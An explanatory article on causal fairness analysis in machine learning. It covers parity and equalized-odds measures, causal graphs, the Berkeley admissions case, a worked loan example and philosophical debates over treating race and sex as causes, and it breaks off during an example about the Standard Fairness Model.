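# Using causal graphs and causal effects to find which sensitive attributes drive group unfairness in machine learning

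## What a causal explanation adds to a measured gap between groups

Causal fairness analysis uses causal graphs and estimates of causal effects to explain why a dataset or predictive model gives one group worse outcomes than another. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to predict outcomes from patterns in past records. Anyone with the records can work out whether women get fewer loans than men, or whether one ethnic group gets higher risk scores than another, but it is much harder to work out why.

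The cause of a gap matters because different causes call for different remedies. If a bank's scoring model lowers applicants' scores for being women, the bank can change the model. If the model does not use sex but the women who apply earn less than the men, changing the model may be the wrong remedy, or only part of the right one. If the women who apply happen to be younger than the men, and the bank prefers older borrowers of either sex, then some of the gap is not an effect of sex. The cause can also matter legally, because US anti-discrimination law often requires a plaintiff to show a causal connection between a practice and a disparity, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*.

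### Two measures of group fairness

*On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) defines group fairness as similar treatment of groups that differ in the value of one or more sensitive attributes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) places two readings of "similar treatment" at the start of the field: demographic parity (also called statistical parity) and equalized odds.

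Write A for the sensitive attribute, with the values 1 and 0 for two groups, Y for the outcome on record, with 1 as the favourable one, and Ŷ for a model's prediction of it. Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0),

where the vertical bar reads "given". If a model recommends approval for 60% of men and 45% of women, parity fails by 15 percentage points. Those 15 points are the raw gap: the difference between two groups in the average outcome or prediction, before any adjustment. The same subtraction works for the recorded outcome Y.

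Equalized odds brings in the record. It holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

When y = 1, the equation compares true positive rates, which are the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome for whom the model also predicts a favourable one. When y = 0, it compares false positive rates.

Both equations use only the frequencies with which A, Y and Ŷ occur together, so a larger sample makes the estimate of a gap more precise but doesn't explain where the gap comes from. Fragkathoulas and colleagues therefore class such measures as observational and separate them from causal criteria. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) argues that in both educational testing and machine learning, measures of association can establish that a disparity exists but cannot uncover the mechanism behind it, even with unlimited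 data.

Another weakness of equalized odds is that it measures a model's errors against Y, which may itself record unfair decisions. Suppose loan officers spent years turning down creditworthy women, and a model learns to reproduce their decisions without error. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, call equalized odds and related criteria "ultimately misleading". Copying unfair decisions is less of a concern where Y records something that nobody decided, such as whether a patient survived for a year.

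### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no cycles. It represents a structural causal model, which sets each variable's value by a rule based on the variables with arrows into it and random influences from outside the diagram. The graph omits the details of these rules. As Plečko and Bareinboim explain, the real assumptions are in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from sex to admission assumes that the committee does not look at sex, while including it only allows for the possibility that it does.

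Three arrangements of variables recur in nearly every such graph.

A confounder creates an association between the attribute and the outcome without lying on a causal path from one to the other. If one ethnic group in a town is older than another, and the bank prefers older borrowers, then age links group membership to approval even though group membership does not cause approval.

A mediator is a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. If sex affects which occupation people enter, and occupation affects pay, then occupation carries part of the effect of sex on pay.

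A collider is a variable that two others affect. Admission is a collider if a college takes anyone with high marks or sporting talent. Among its students, the athletes will then tend to have lower marks, even if marks and sporting talent were unrelated among the applicants.

Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share a value of it, and its effect depends on the variable's causal role. Conditioning on a confounder removes a distortion, conditioning on a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and conditioning on a collider creates an association that was not there before. Controlling for every variable in a dataset is therefore a common but bad practice, and the dataset itself does not show which role each variable plays.

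The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that value. P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the frequency of a favourable outcome among people who have A = 1. P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the frequency that would result if A were set to 1 for everybody, which in the model means replacing the rule for A with the constant 1 and leaving all the other rules unchanged. People with gold credit cards repay their loans more often than others, but giving every applicant a gold card would not make them repay. Similarly, the raw gap is the difference between the observed frequencies P(Y = 1 | A = 1) and P(Y = 1 | A = 0), while the total effect of A is the difference between P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)). Any part of the raw gap left after subtracting the total effect is spurious, meaning that the attribute did not produce it.

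### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard illustration comes from graduate admissions. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%), a raw gap of 9.7 percentage points. If men and women had had equal chances of admission, about 277 more women would have been admitted, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

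Departments largely decide which graduate applicants to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of 277 women. They could test 85 of the 101 departments. Four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined deficit of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined deficit of 64. The department-level results therefore did not account for the overall shortfall.

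Differences in where men and women applied explained the gap. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard for anyone to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore recalculated the expected number of women admitted by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by its number of female applicants, then adding the results, which gave 1,433. The departments had admitted 1,493 women, a surplus of 60 that chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand. Statisticians call this kind of reversal, in which a pattern in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups, Simpson's paradox.

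Many later accounts, Plečko and Bareinboim's among them, put the gap at 14 points instead of 9.7. The larger figure belongs to the six largest departments alone. R Project's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the documentation for a dataset that statistics courses often use, gives the totals: 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%). These departments received over a third of all applications. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, describe them as typical of the campus except that the bias looks worse, and list them by letter. Their counts show how differently the two sexes spread their applications:

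| Department | Share of the men who applied there | Share of the women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, where most applicants got in. Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall admission rates as if the same proportions of men and women had applied to each department, and got 39% for men and 43% for women.

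In the causal graph that fits this account, sex has an arrow to department and department has an arrow to admission, so department is a mediator. A third arrow may run directly from sex to admission. The comparison within departments concerns only this direct arrow, and on the whole it showed no disadvantage to women. It does not measure the effect that runs through department. Bickel and colleagues discussed that effect, writing that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. They attributed this to earlier schooling, not to the admissions committees. Their data are consistent with that explanation, but also with ones that put some of the blame on departments. For example, a department known for treating women badly would attract few female applicants, which would produce the same figures.

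Even the verdict on the committees depends on assumptions that cannot be checked from the admission figures. One is that the men and women who apply to a given field are equally qualified. If only exceptionally strong women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination. Another assumption, raised in an exchange between Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal, is that no omitted factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If an applicant's state of residence affects both, department is a collider, with arrows into it from sex and from residence. Men and women within a single department may then differ in where they come from even if the whole pool shows no such difference, so a comparison that conditions on department mixes the effect of sex with that of residence. The two effects could cancel out and hide real discrimination.

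Plečko and Bareinboim adapt the case into an example with two invented universities. In both, half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments. The first university ignores sex and admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants, so it admits 59% of men and 45% of women overall. The second ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Both have a gap of 14 percentage points, but only the second discriminates directly. They also prove that, in general, a nonzero raw gap does not show which of a direct effect, an indirect effect or a spurious association is present, because it mixes all three.

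### A loan example

An invented lender makes it possible to follow the arithmetic with every mechanism in view. The lender has ruled on a large number of applications, half of them from each of two ethnic groups, A = 1 and A = 0. Three further variables take the values 1 and 0:

- Z is 1 if the applicant lives in a prosperous region. The two groups settled in different parts of the country generations ago, so region goes with group, but an applicant's group does not bring the region about. Z is a confounder.
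- M is 1 if the applicant has a secure job. Employers treat the groups differently, so group affects M, and M is a mediator.
- Y is 1 if the lender approved the loan.

In group A = 1, 80% of applicants live in a prosperous region, against 40% in group A = 0. The shares with a secure job are 70% and 50%, and within each group they are the same in both kinds of region. That last condition is unrealistic, but it keeps the sums short. The lender's rule is

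P(Y = 1 | A, Z, M) = 0.2 + 0.05A + 0.2Z + 0.4M.

An applicant thus starts from a 20% chance of approval and gains 5 points for belonging to group 1, 20 for the region and 40 for the job. Because the rule only adds things up, each group's approval rate follows from putting its averages of Z and M into the formula:

A = 1: 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.69

A = 0: 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.48

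The raw gap is 0.69 − 0.48 = 0.21.

A second lender uses only ethnic group in its decisions, following the rule P(Y = 1) = 0.48 + 0.21A. It also approves 69% of one group and 48% of the other, so an auditor who has only the approval rates cannot tell it from the first lender, which gives most of its weight to jobs and regions.

With the full records, the auditor could tell them apart, since a secure job raises the approval rate at the first lender and makes no difference at the second. But even the full records cannot exclude a third possibility. Suppose the two groups live in different places because landlords have kept members of group 0 out of the prosperous regions during the applicants' own lifetimes. Group now affects region, so the arrow runs from A to Z, and Z is a mediator too. The frequency of each combination of A, Z, M and Y stays the same, yet the total effect of group on approval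 is now the whole 0.21, where under the original graph it is 0.13. The difference of 0.08 comes with region, and whether it counts as an effect of ethnic group depends on how the groups came to live where they do, which the lender's files do not record.

The absence of a gap is no easier to interpret. Ferrara warns that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel in the overall rates. This happens in the loan example if the lender takes off 16 points for group 1 instead of adding 5. The approval rate for A = 1 falls to 0.2 − 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.48, the same as for A = 0. Demographic parity then holds exactly, even though the lender marks every applicant in group 1 down by 16 points relative to an identical applicant from the other group.

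### The order of the work

To explain a gap of 0.21, an analyst first decides which outcome to explain and what it can mean to call race or sex a cause of it. The analyst then draws the graph, taking most of the arrows from domain knowledge. Causal discovery, which infers arrows from data under stated assumptions, may add or challenge others. Since the direction of a single arrow changed the answer from 0.13 to 0.21, the analyst next checks how much the answer changes under other defensible graphs. The analyst then estimates the total effect, followed by the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap. If a dataset contains several sensitive attributes, the analyst can compare their effects, allowing for the possibility that one attribute acts through another or combines with it. If a model stands between the records and the decisions, a further step separates the disparity the model adds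 from the disparity it inherits from its data. Finally, the analyst tests whether unrecorded causes, or how people were selected into the data, could change the result.

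## Fixing the question: which outcome, and in what sense race or sex is a cause

An analyst who asks whether sex or race drives the unfairness has to say what the unfairness is, and the loan example offers more than one candidate. Suppose the lender replaces its officers with a scoring model that gives each applicant a predicted chance of approval but leaves out the 5 points for belonging to group 1:

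Ŷ = 0.2 + 0.2Z + 0.4M.

The average score is 0.64 in group 1 and 0.48 in group 0. The raw gap in scores is 0.16, compared with 0.21 in the recorded approvals, and the total effect of group drops from 0.13 to 0.08 because group now affects the score only through jobs. The analyst could also take the model's error, Y − Ŷ, as the outcome. The model's average score is 0.05 below the recorded approval rate for group 1 and matches it for group 0. An auditor who treats the old approvals as the truth would conclude that the model is biased against group 1, even though the officers had favoured that group.

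### Labels, predictions and errors

A recorded outcome can also be a poor proxy for the outcome of interest. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a risk tool that covers roughly 200 million people a year in the United States and uses patients' predicted costs as a measure of how ill they are. Black patients generally cost less because they face more barriers to care. Only 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra care were Black, and the researchers who investigated it found that correcting the bias would raise that share to 46.5%. Because the effect of race on recorded costs reflects access to care, an analyst who wants to know whether the tool passes over sick Black patients needs to use illness itself as the outcome.

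Measuring unfairness by error rates requires further choices. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, became the subject of a public dispute when the news organisation ProPublica showed that its false positive rates differed between groups. Other researchers found that it satisfied predictive parity, which means that a prediction of reoffending was correct equally often in each group. Both findings were right, and Carey and Wu explain that an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy all such criteria at once when the groups reoffend at different rates.

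These outcomes all have causal versions. Write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have if A were 1, and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have if A were 0. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and nobody ever observes both for one person. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, define causal parity as an average difference of zero between Y(1) and Y(0), and they substitute Ŷ for Y when the model's predictions are at issue. Their causal version of equalized odds requires

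P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1) = P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | Y(0) = 1),

and the same equality for people whose outcome is unfavourable. Ordinary equalized odds compares two groups of people, whereas this condition compares two imagined worlds, one in which decision-makers treat everybody as a member of group 1 and one in which they treat everybody as a member of group 0. The people to the right of the vertical bar need not be the same in both worlds, since some applicants would get a loan only if the lender took them for members of group 1. An effect on an error rate is therefore harder to read than an effect on approvals. It can arise because the predictions change or because different people enter the count.

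The analyst must also choose the groups to compare. With three or more ethnic groups there is no single effect of ethnicity, and Rahmattalabi and Xiang suggest comparing each group with a baseline group. They suggest the same for combinations of race and gender. Records can also omit a group. If a form offers only "male" and "female", and an employer treats nonbinary applicants differently from either, the estimated effect of gender averages over treatments that the data do not distinguish.

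Even with two groups, someone has to decide what else changes when group membership changes. In the US Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. More data on the employer's decisions would not have settled which comparison to use. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that the choice between such comparisons is partly a moral one.

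### "No causation without manipulation"

All of this assumes that race and sex can have effects. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which casts doubt on that assumption. A drug can be a cause because a doctor could have withheld it from a patient who took it, so the question of what would have happened without it has a definite meaning. It is much less clear what would have to change for a particular Black applicant to have been white. Holland's criterion, quoted in the course notes *Causes*, was that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

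Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, concluded that analysts are wrong to read regression results for race as effects of race. He still gave race a role in causal studies, because the effect of something people can manipulate may differ between races. In the loan example, an analyst following his approach would ask whether a secure job raises the chance of approval more in one group than in the other. It adds 40 points in both, so the lender would pass this test despite giving group 1 an unearned bonus of 5 points, which makes the approach awkward for studying discrimination.

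The slogan's implications depend on what "manipulable" means, which Holland did not specify, as *Causal Agnosticism about Race* points out. If it meant that an experimenter could actually make the change, the slogan would rule out too much, since smoking causes cancer even though no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) proposes a better criterion, which is whether the attribute can vary independently of a person's other properties, at least in thought. If changing someone's race meant changing everything else about them, there would be no difference between race causing an outcome and race merely being evidence for it.

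The problem is often that too many manipulations are possible. One could change a person's appearance, how others see that person, or whether the society has racial disparities, and each change would have its own effects. Some would also be irrelevant. Weinberger considers an imaginary experiment that alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. Even if this made sense, it would not help a candidate who was turned down for a job last week, because someone who had lived that other life might never have applied.

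Some sensitive attributes don't have this problem. Suk's graphs for test items treat the group variable as a treatment, and Suk gives socioeconomic status as an example. Families gain and lose income, so it is fairly clear what a change in status would involve.

### Race as the decision-maker perceives it

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) respond to the objection by studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can easily change what an employer believes it to be. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner proposes that the treatment begins when the decision-maker under study first perceives the trait.

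In the best-known experiment of this kind, which predates the proposal, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. According to Mossé and colleagues, the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, and a better résumé raised the chance of a callback more when the name sounded white. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the result. According to Weinberger, the experimenters chose the names using birth-certificate data and a survey, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which respondents did not perceive that way.

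Researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison using ordinary records. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers take race into account.

Studies of perception are narrow. An experiment with names measures how employers react to names, and Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that the result would have been different if the experimenters had varied applicants' zip codes instead. Perceived race also cannot replace race throughout a causal graph. In Weinberger's example graph, race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. The current employer's perception may explain the direct arrow, but not how the candidate came by her qualifications years earlier.

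Perceived race can also differ from actual race. If an employer rejects a white candidate whom he wrongly believes to be Black, perceived race has affected the decision, but Weinberger thinks it debatable whether the candidate has suffered racial discrimination. A dataset that holds only self-reported race would record this case as the rejection of a white candidate, so an estimate from that dataset is not quite an estimate of the effect of perceived race. For a scoring model, the nearest equivalent to changing perceived race is changing the entry for A in its inputs, which leaves region and other clues to group unchanged.

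Holland's objection therefore casts doubt on estimates of how group membership affects people over their whole lives, such as the total effect of 0.13 in the loan example. The callback difference still holds, and the objection does not apply to raw gaps because they are not causal claims.

### The objection from social construction

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a stronger objection to giving sex its own node. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a distinct mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley graph, where sex affects department and both affect admission, modularity requires sex to be separate from the pattern of department choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it is, because part of being a woman, as a social status, is facing the expectation that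 certain fields are not for women. They argue that the fact that "math is a male-y thing" is part of what sex means rather than one of its effects.

They call such relations constitutive. Hydrogen and oxygen make up water rather than cause it. If a chemist removes a hydrogen from a water molecule, there is no reason to expect what remains to behave like water. Their social example is religion. A graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Modularity would then imply that if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would keep its current meaning and its other effects. They concede that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but they claim that the category would become a different one if the practice disappeared.

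Their argument that sex must be a category of this kind starts from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind, but she does not commit the special wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't matter in the rest of social life. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and faced similar patterns elsewhere, rejecting them would be a different act. So the features that analysts draw as effects of sex are the ones that make sex discrimination worth worrying about. An analyst who holds those features fixed to isolate "sex on its own" may measure something no more troubling than discrimination by earlobe shape.

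The estimates most at risk are those that hold one of these features constant, including the usual separation of direct from indirect effects. Berkeley's 1973 admission rates within each department would still be correct, but equal rates would not show an absence of sex discrimination if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that choice of department is part of what sex is. They would replace the causal graph with a diagram of what constitutes the category, and then debate which ways of acting on that category are unfair. That debate may well be necessary, but their proposal does not include a way to calculate how much of a gap comes from each source.

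Treating perceived race, instead of race itself, as the cause does not obviously help. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) that people often do not perceive race separately from the other features relevant to a decision, because how they perceive race partly determines how they perceive those features. The résumé experiment hints at this. If the same improvement in a résumé raises callbacks less under a Black-sounding name, employers may be reading the résumé's contents differently. In that case, the experiment did not vary race while keeping everything else the same in the employer's eyes. The 50% difference in callbacks is real on either view, and the dispute is about what to call it.

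### Counterfactuals about a single person

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) examines claims about individuals, such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." Claims of this form underlie counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. Under this criterion, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

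To evaluate the sentence about Nora, one needs a view of what race is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main views fit the sentence badly. Sceptics about race hold that there are no races, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power made the categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can change such a category for one person while everything else stays the same. The third view treats race as a biological trait, which would be easy to change in a model, but this view is scientifically outdated. They think appealing to perceived race only postpones the problem, because one would still have to say what is being perceived.

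Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which imaginary Nora to consider. According to the philosopher David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds that meet its condition and are otherwise most similar to ours. For a thrown rock and a broken window, people mostly agree on which worlds those are. For Nora, one could keep her neighbourhood and change her parents, or keep her income and change her schooling, and the verdict on the loan may depend on the choice. They propose a checklist rather than a ban. Designers would state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they hold fixed and why.

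Their argument is strongest against explanations that a lender might give to Nora herself. It is weaker against the résumé experiment, which compares callback rates for two résumés that differ in the name and doesn't require anyone to describe the life Jamal would have led if he were white.

### Replies to the objections

In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2013) avoid imagining a change of race by asking how much of a disparity would remain if another variable, such as socioeconomic status, had the same distribution in both groups. They explain in *Rejoinder* (2014) that one aim of the work was to interpret regressions causally without an intervention on race itself.

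In the loan example, suppose a programme raised the share of group 0 with secure jobs from 50% to 70%, the same as in group 1. The group's approval rate would rise by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, from 0.48 to 0.56, and a gap of 0.13 would remain. If the programme also equalised the regions, only the 5-point bonus would be left. (The remaining 0.13 matches the total effect of group by coincidence. It combines the bonus with the 8 points that come from region, while the total effect combines the bonus with the 8 points that come from jobs.)

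These figures are causal claims about jobs and regions, so they still hold only if a secure job raises an applicant's chances. They are also the figures a policymaker would want. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that they are relevant to discrimination, because the approval gap in a world where the groups had equal jobs does not show whether the lender discriminates in this one. That seems right, but it limits how the estimate can be used without making it meaningless.

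A different reply, from Sen and Wasow (2016) in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treats race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can study causally, for instance by exposing people to a racial cue. This approach accepts that race is socially constructed and gives up on a single effect of race. Weinberger objects that it does not explain why a particular element matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed names in order to change what employers would infer about race, which makes the name a signal of race rather than a part of it.

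Weinberger's own account builds on that point. In it, a category C, such as race, affects a signal S, such as a name, which affects the outcome Y. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, but leaves C unchanged. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. An experimenter cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is also a social construct.

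This approach stops working when there are too many signals to list. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not counted against her, because people read a smile differently on a man. A fairer test would adjust the smile and every other gesture with a gendered meaning, but then nothing would be left to hold constant. Weinberger concludes that causal questions about race and sex make most sense for specific decisions in well-defined settings. He adds that his account does not help separate the influence of race from that of class.

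Mossé and colleagues doubt that Weinberger has answered the constructivists, because treating names, schools and neighbourhoods as signals of race leaves little for race itself to consist of except looks and ancestry. They prefer to place race and its constituents in two separate models, one a simplified version of the other, so that modularity has to hold only within each model. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red will respond the same way whether the experimenter swaps crimson for cyan or scarlet for turquoise. It is therefore correct to say that redness causes the pecking, even though anything red must be some particular shade. Race could be a cause in the same sense if different ways of changing its constituents had roughly the same effect.

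This turns part of a philosophical dispute into an empirical one. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé changes the likely race of the applicant, and so does changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If the two changes move callbacks by similar amounts, it is reasonable to report an effect of race. If they do not, the analyst should report separate effects of names and universities. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race would pass such a test across many settings, so the defence is conditional. It also assumes that the experiment does not change the category itself. A modest number of invented résumés probably would not, but a policy that changed where a whole population lived or studied might.

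### Which variables come after the attribute

The meaning an analyst gives to A determines which variables can be its effects. In the loan example, the following readings are all coherent, and each gives a different number.

| What changes | Settled before the change | Can respond to the change | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's perception of the applicant's group | Region, job | Approval | 0.05 |
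| Employers' perception of the applicant's group | Region | Job, approval | 0.08 |
| Group membership from birth, where group does not affect region | Region | Job, approval | 0.13 |
| Group membership from birth, where landlords kept group 0 out of prosperous regions | Nothing in the records | Region, job, approval | 0.21 |

A regulator investigating the lender would want the 0.05 figure. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that anti-discrimination cases typically concern the conduct of a particular employer or institution, which is not liable for how schools treated an applicant earlier. Someone studying how a society treats group 0 would want one of the larger figures, because holding jobs constant would underestimate the problem.

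Health researchers face the same choice when they adjust for socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* notes that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, since that position is a product of earlier history, while position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator.

With perceived attributes, the same issue depends on the time from which the analyst measures the effect. Rahmattalabi and Xiang imagine a company whose interviewers mark women down unfairly and whose managers then hire strictly by interview score. An analyst who measures the effect of gender from the final decision will treat the score as background, compare men and women with equal scores, and find no effect. If the analyst instead starts when the company first reads the résumé, the score becomes a possible result of discrimination,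 and the analysis can detect the unfair marking. However, the earlier start leaves fewer variables available as background, so it is harder to argue that the men and women being compared were alike in every other relevant way at that point.

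## Drawing the causal graph from knowledge of the domain

Once an analyst has decided what a change in A means, they must place every other variable in the records in the graph. A full causal graph requires a judgement about each pair of variables, since leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to study who in the United States earns more than $50,000 a year, has 14 attributes and an income label. That makes 105 pairs, and few experts could defend a judgement about every one. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, observe that people usually don't know all the causal relations in a dataset, and that some of their beliefs may not match the data. But people often know the order of the variables in time, which rules out many arrows, such as one from grades to ethnicity.

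### The Standard Fairness Model

The Standard Fairness Model, a template graph that Plečko and Bareinboim designed, replaces most of these judgements with a sorting task. Each variable goes into one of four groups: the sensitive attribute A, the background variables Z, which A does not affect, the mediators M, which A may affect, and the outcome Y. Z and M can each hold many variables or none. The template then supplies the arrows:

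- from A to M and to Y
- from Z to M and to Y
- from M to Y

A dashed double-headed arrow between A and Z represents unrecorded common causes, such as the historical events that led the two ethnic groups in the loan example to settle in different regions. The analyst does not have to explain that history, but must claim that an applicant's group did not cause the applicant's region.

As in any causal graph, each connection left out of the template is an assumption. The assumptions here are that A and M have no effect on Z, that Y has no effect on anything else in the graph, and that no unrecorded variable influences two of the groups, except that one may influence both A and Z.

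The analyst also doesn't have to specify how the variables within Z, or within M, affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the template's assumptions, these arrows don't change the total effect or the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap. For the Adult data, the analyst therefore only has to choose A and Y and sort the other 13 variables into Z and M.

### Sorting the variables one at a time

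Three questions are enough to place most variables.

A variable that comes after the outcome is left out. For example, whether an applicant bought a house the following year depends partly on whether the lender approved the loan, so comparing only applicants who match on this variable would distort the result.

A variable goes into M if the sensitive attribute A could have affected it, and otherwise into Z. Plečko and Bareinboim define M as the variables that A "possibly" affects, so doubtful cases go into M. This convention can change the results. In the loan example, moving region from Z to M raises the total effect from 0.13 to 0.21.

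Treating a variable as a mediator when it has no effect on the outcome can bias the estimated direct effect of a sensitive attribute. Cohausz and colleagues imagine two university courses that motivated students tend to pass. The professor in the first course discriminates against one gender, and the grading in the second is fair. Passing the first course has no effect on passing the second. Suppose the records omit motivation and the analyst treats the first result as a mediator. Among the students who passed the first course, those of the gender the professor marked down will tend to be more motivated. They will therefore do better in the second course, and gender will appear to affect the second result directly.

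Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, with race as A and classification as high-risk as Y. They put sex and age in Z, and the number of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the degree of the current charge in M. Sex fits in Z because race does not affect it. Age is harder to place, because the file gives a person's age at the time of the assessment, and race affects that age if police arrest members of one group younger. Prior offences clearly belong in M, but the count covers only offences that came to official notice, so this path includes the effects of policing as well as of conduct. Whether the person went on to reoffend is left out because it comes after the classification.

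Their other example uses 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned on average $14,000 a year more than women. They did the sorting themselves, and another analyst could object to it.

| Variable | Group | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Z | Men and women may leave government work at different ages |
| Race, nationality | Z | Sex affects neither, but it may affect who of each race or nationality takes a government job |
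| Marital and family status | M | Higher pay may make marriage more likely, which would reverse the arrow |
| Education | M | It is background if the question is only how the employer treats women |
| Work-related information | M | Employer and employee may settle duties and pay together |

Marital status is the entry most open to dispute. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate a direct effect of sex of about $9,980 and an indirect effect of about $5,130, which includes any effect through marriage and family. If the analyst moved marital status to Z, that part would count as spurious. If pay affects marriage, neither group is right, because the template has no arrow out of Y. Dropping the variable is not safe either, because any effect of sex through marriage would then count as direct.

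Attributes protected by the same law can belong in different places in the causal graph. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, note that US credit law protects marital status and age as well as race and sex. Cohausz and colleagues propose three tiers, with sensitive attributes first, other predictors next and the outcome last, and no arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. This order suits race and sex, but it suits marital status less well because losing a job can lead to a divorce. With age, the analyst also has to decide where to divide the groups. Regoli and colleagues warn that comparing people under 30 with people over 60 may show no disadvantage even though people aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than people aged 60 to 65.

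### What the template cannot express

The template has no place for an unrecorded cause that a mediator and the outcome share. Suppose that half of the applicants in each group and region of the loan example have a good credit history, which the records omit. Employers check credit histories, so a good one raises the chance of a secure job from 49% to 91% in group 1 and from 25% to 75% in group 0. The lender checks them too, and its real rule, with C = 1 for a good history, is

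P(Y = 1 | A, Z, M, C) = 0.1 + 0.09A + 0.2Z + 0.2M + 0.4C.

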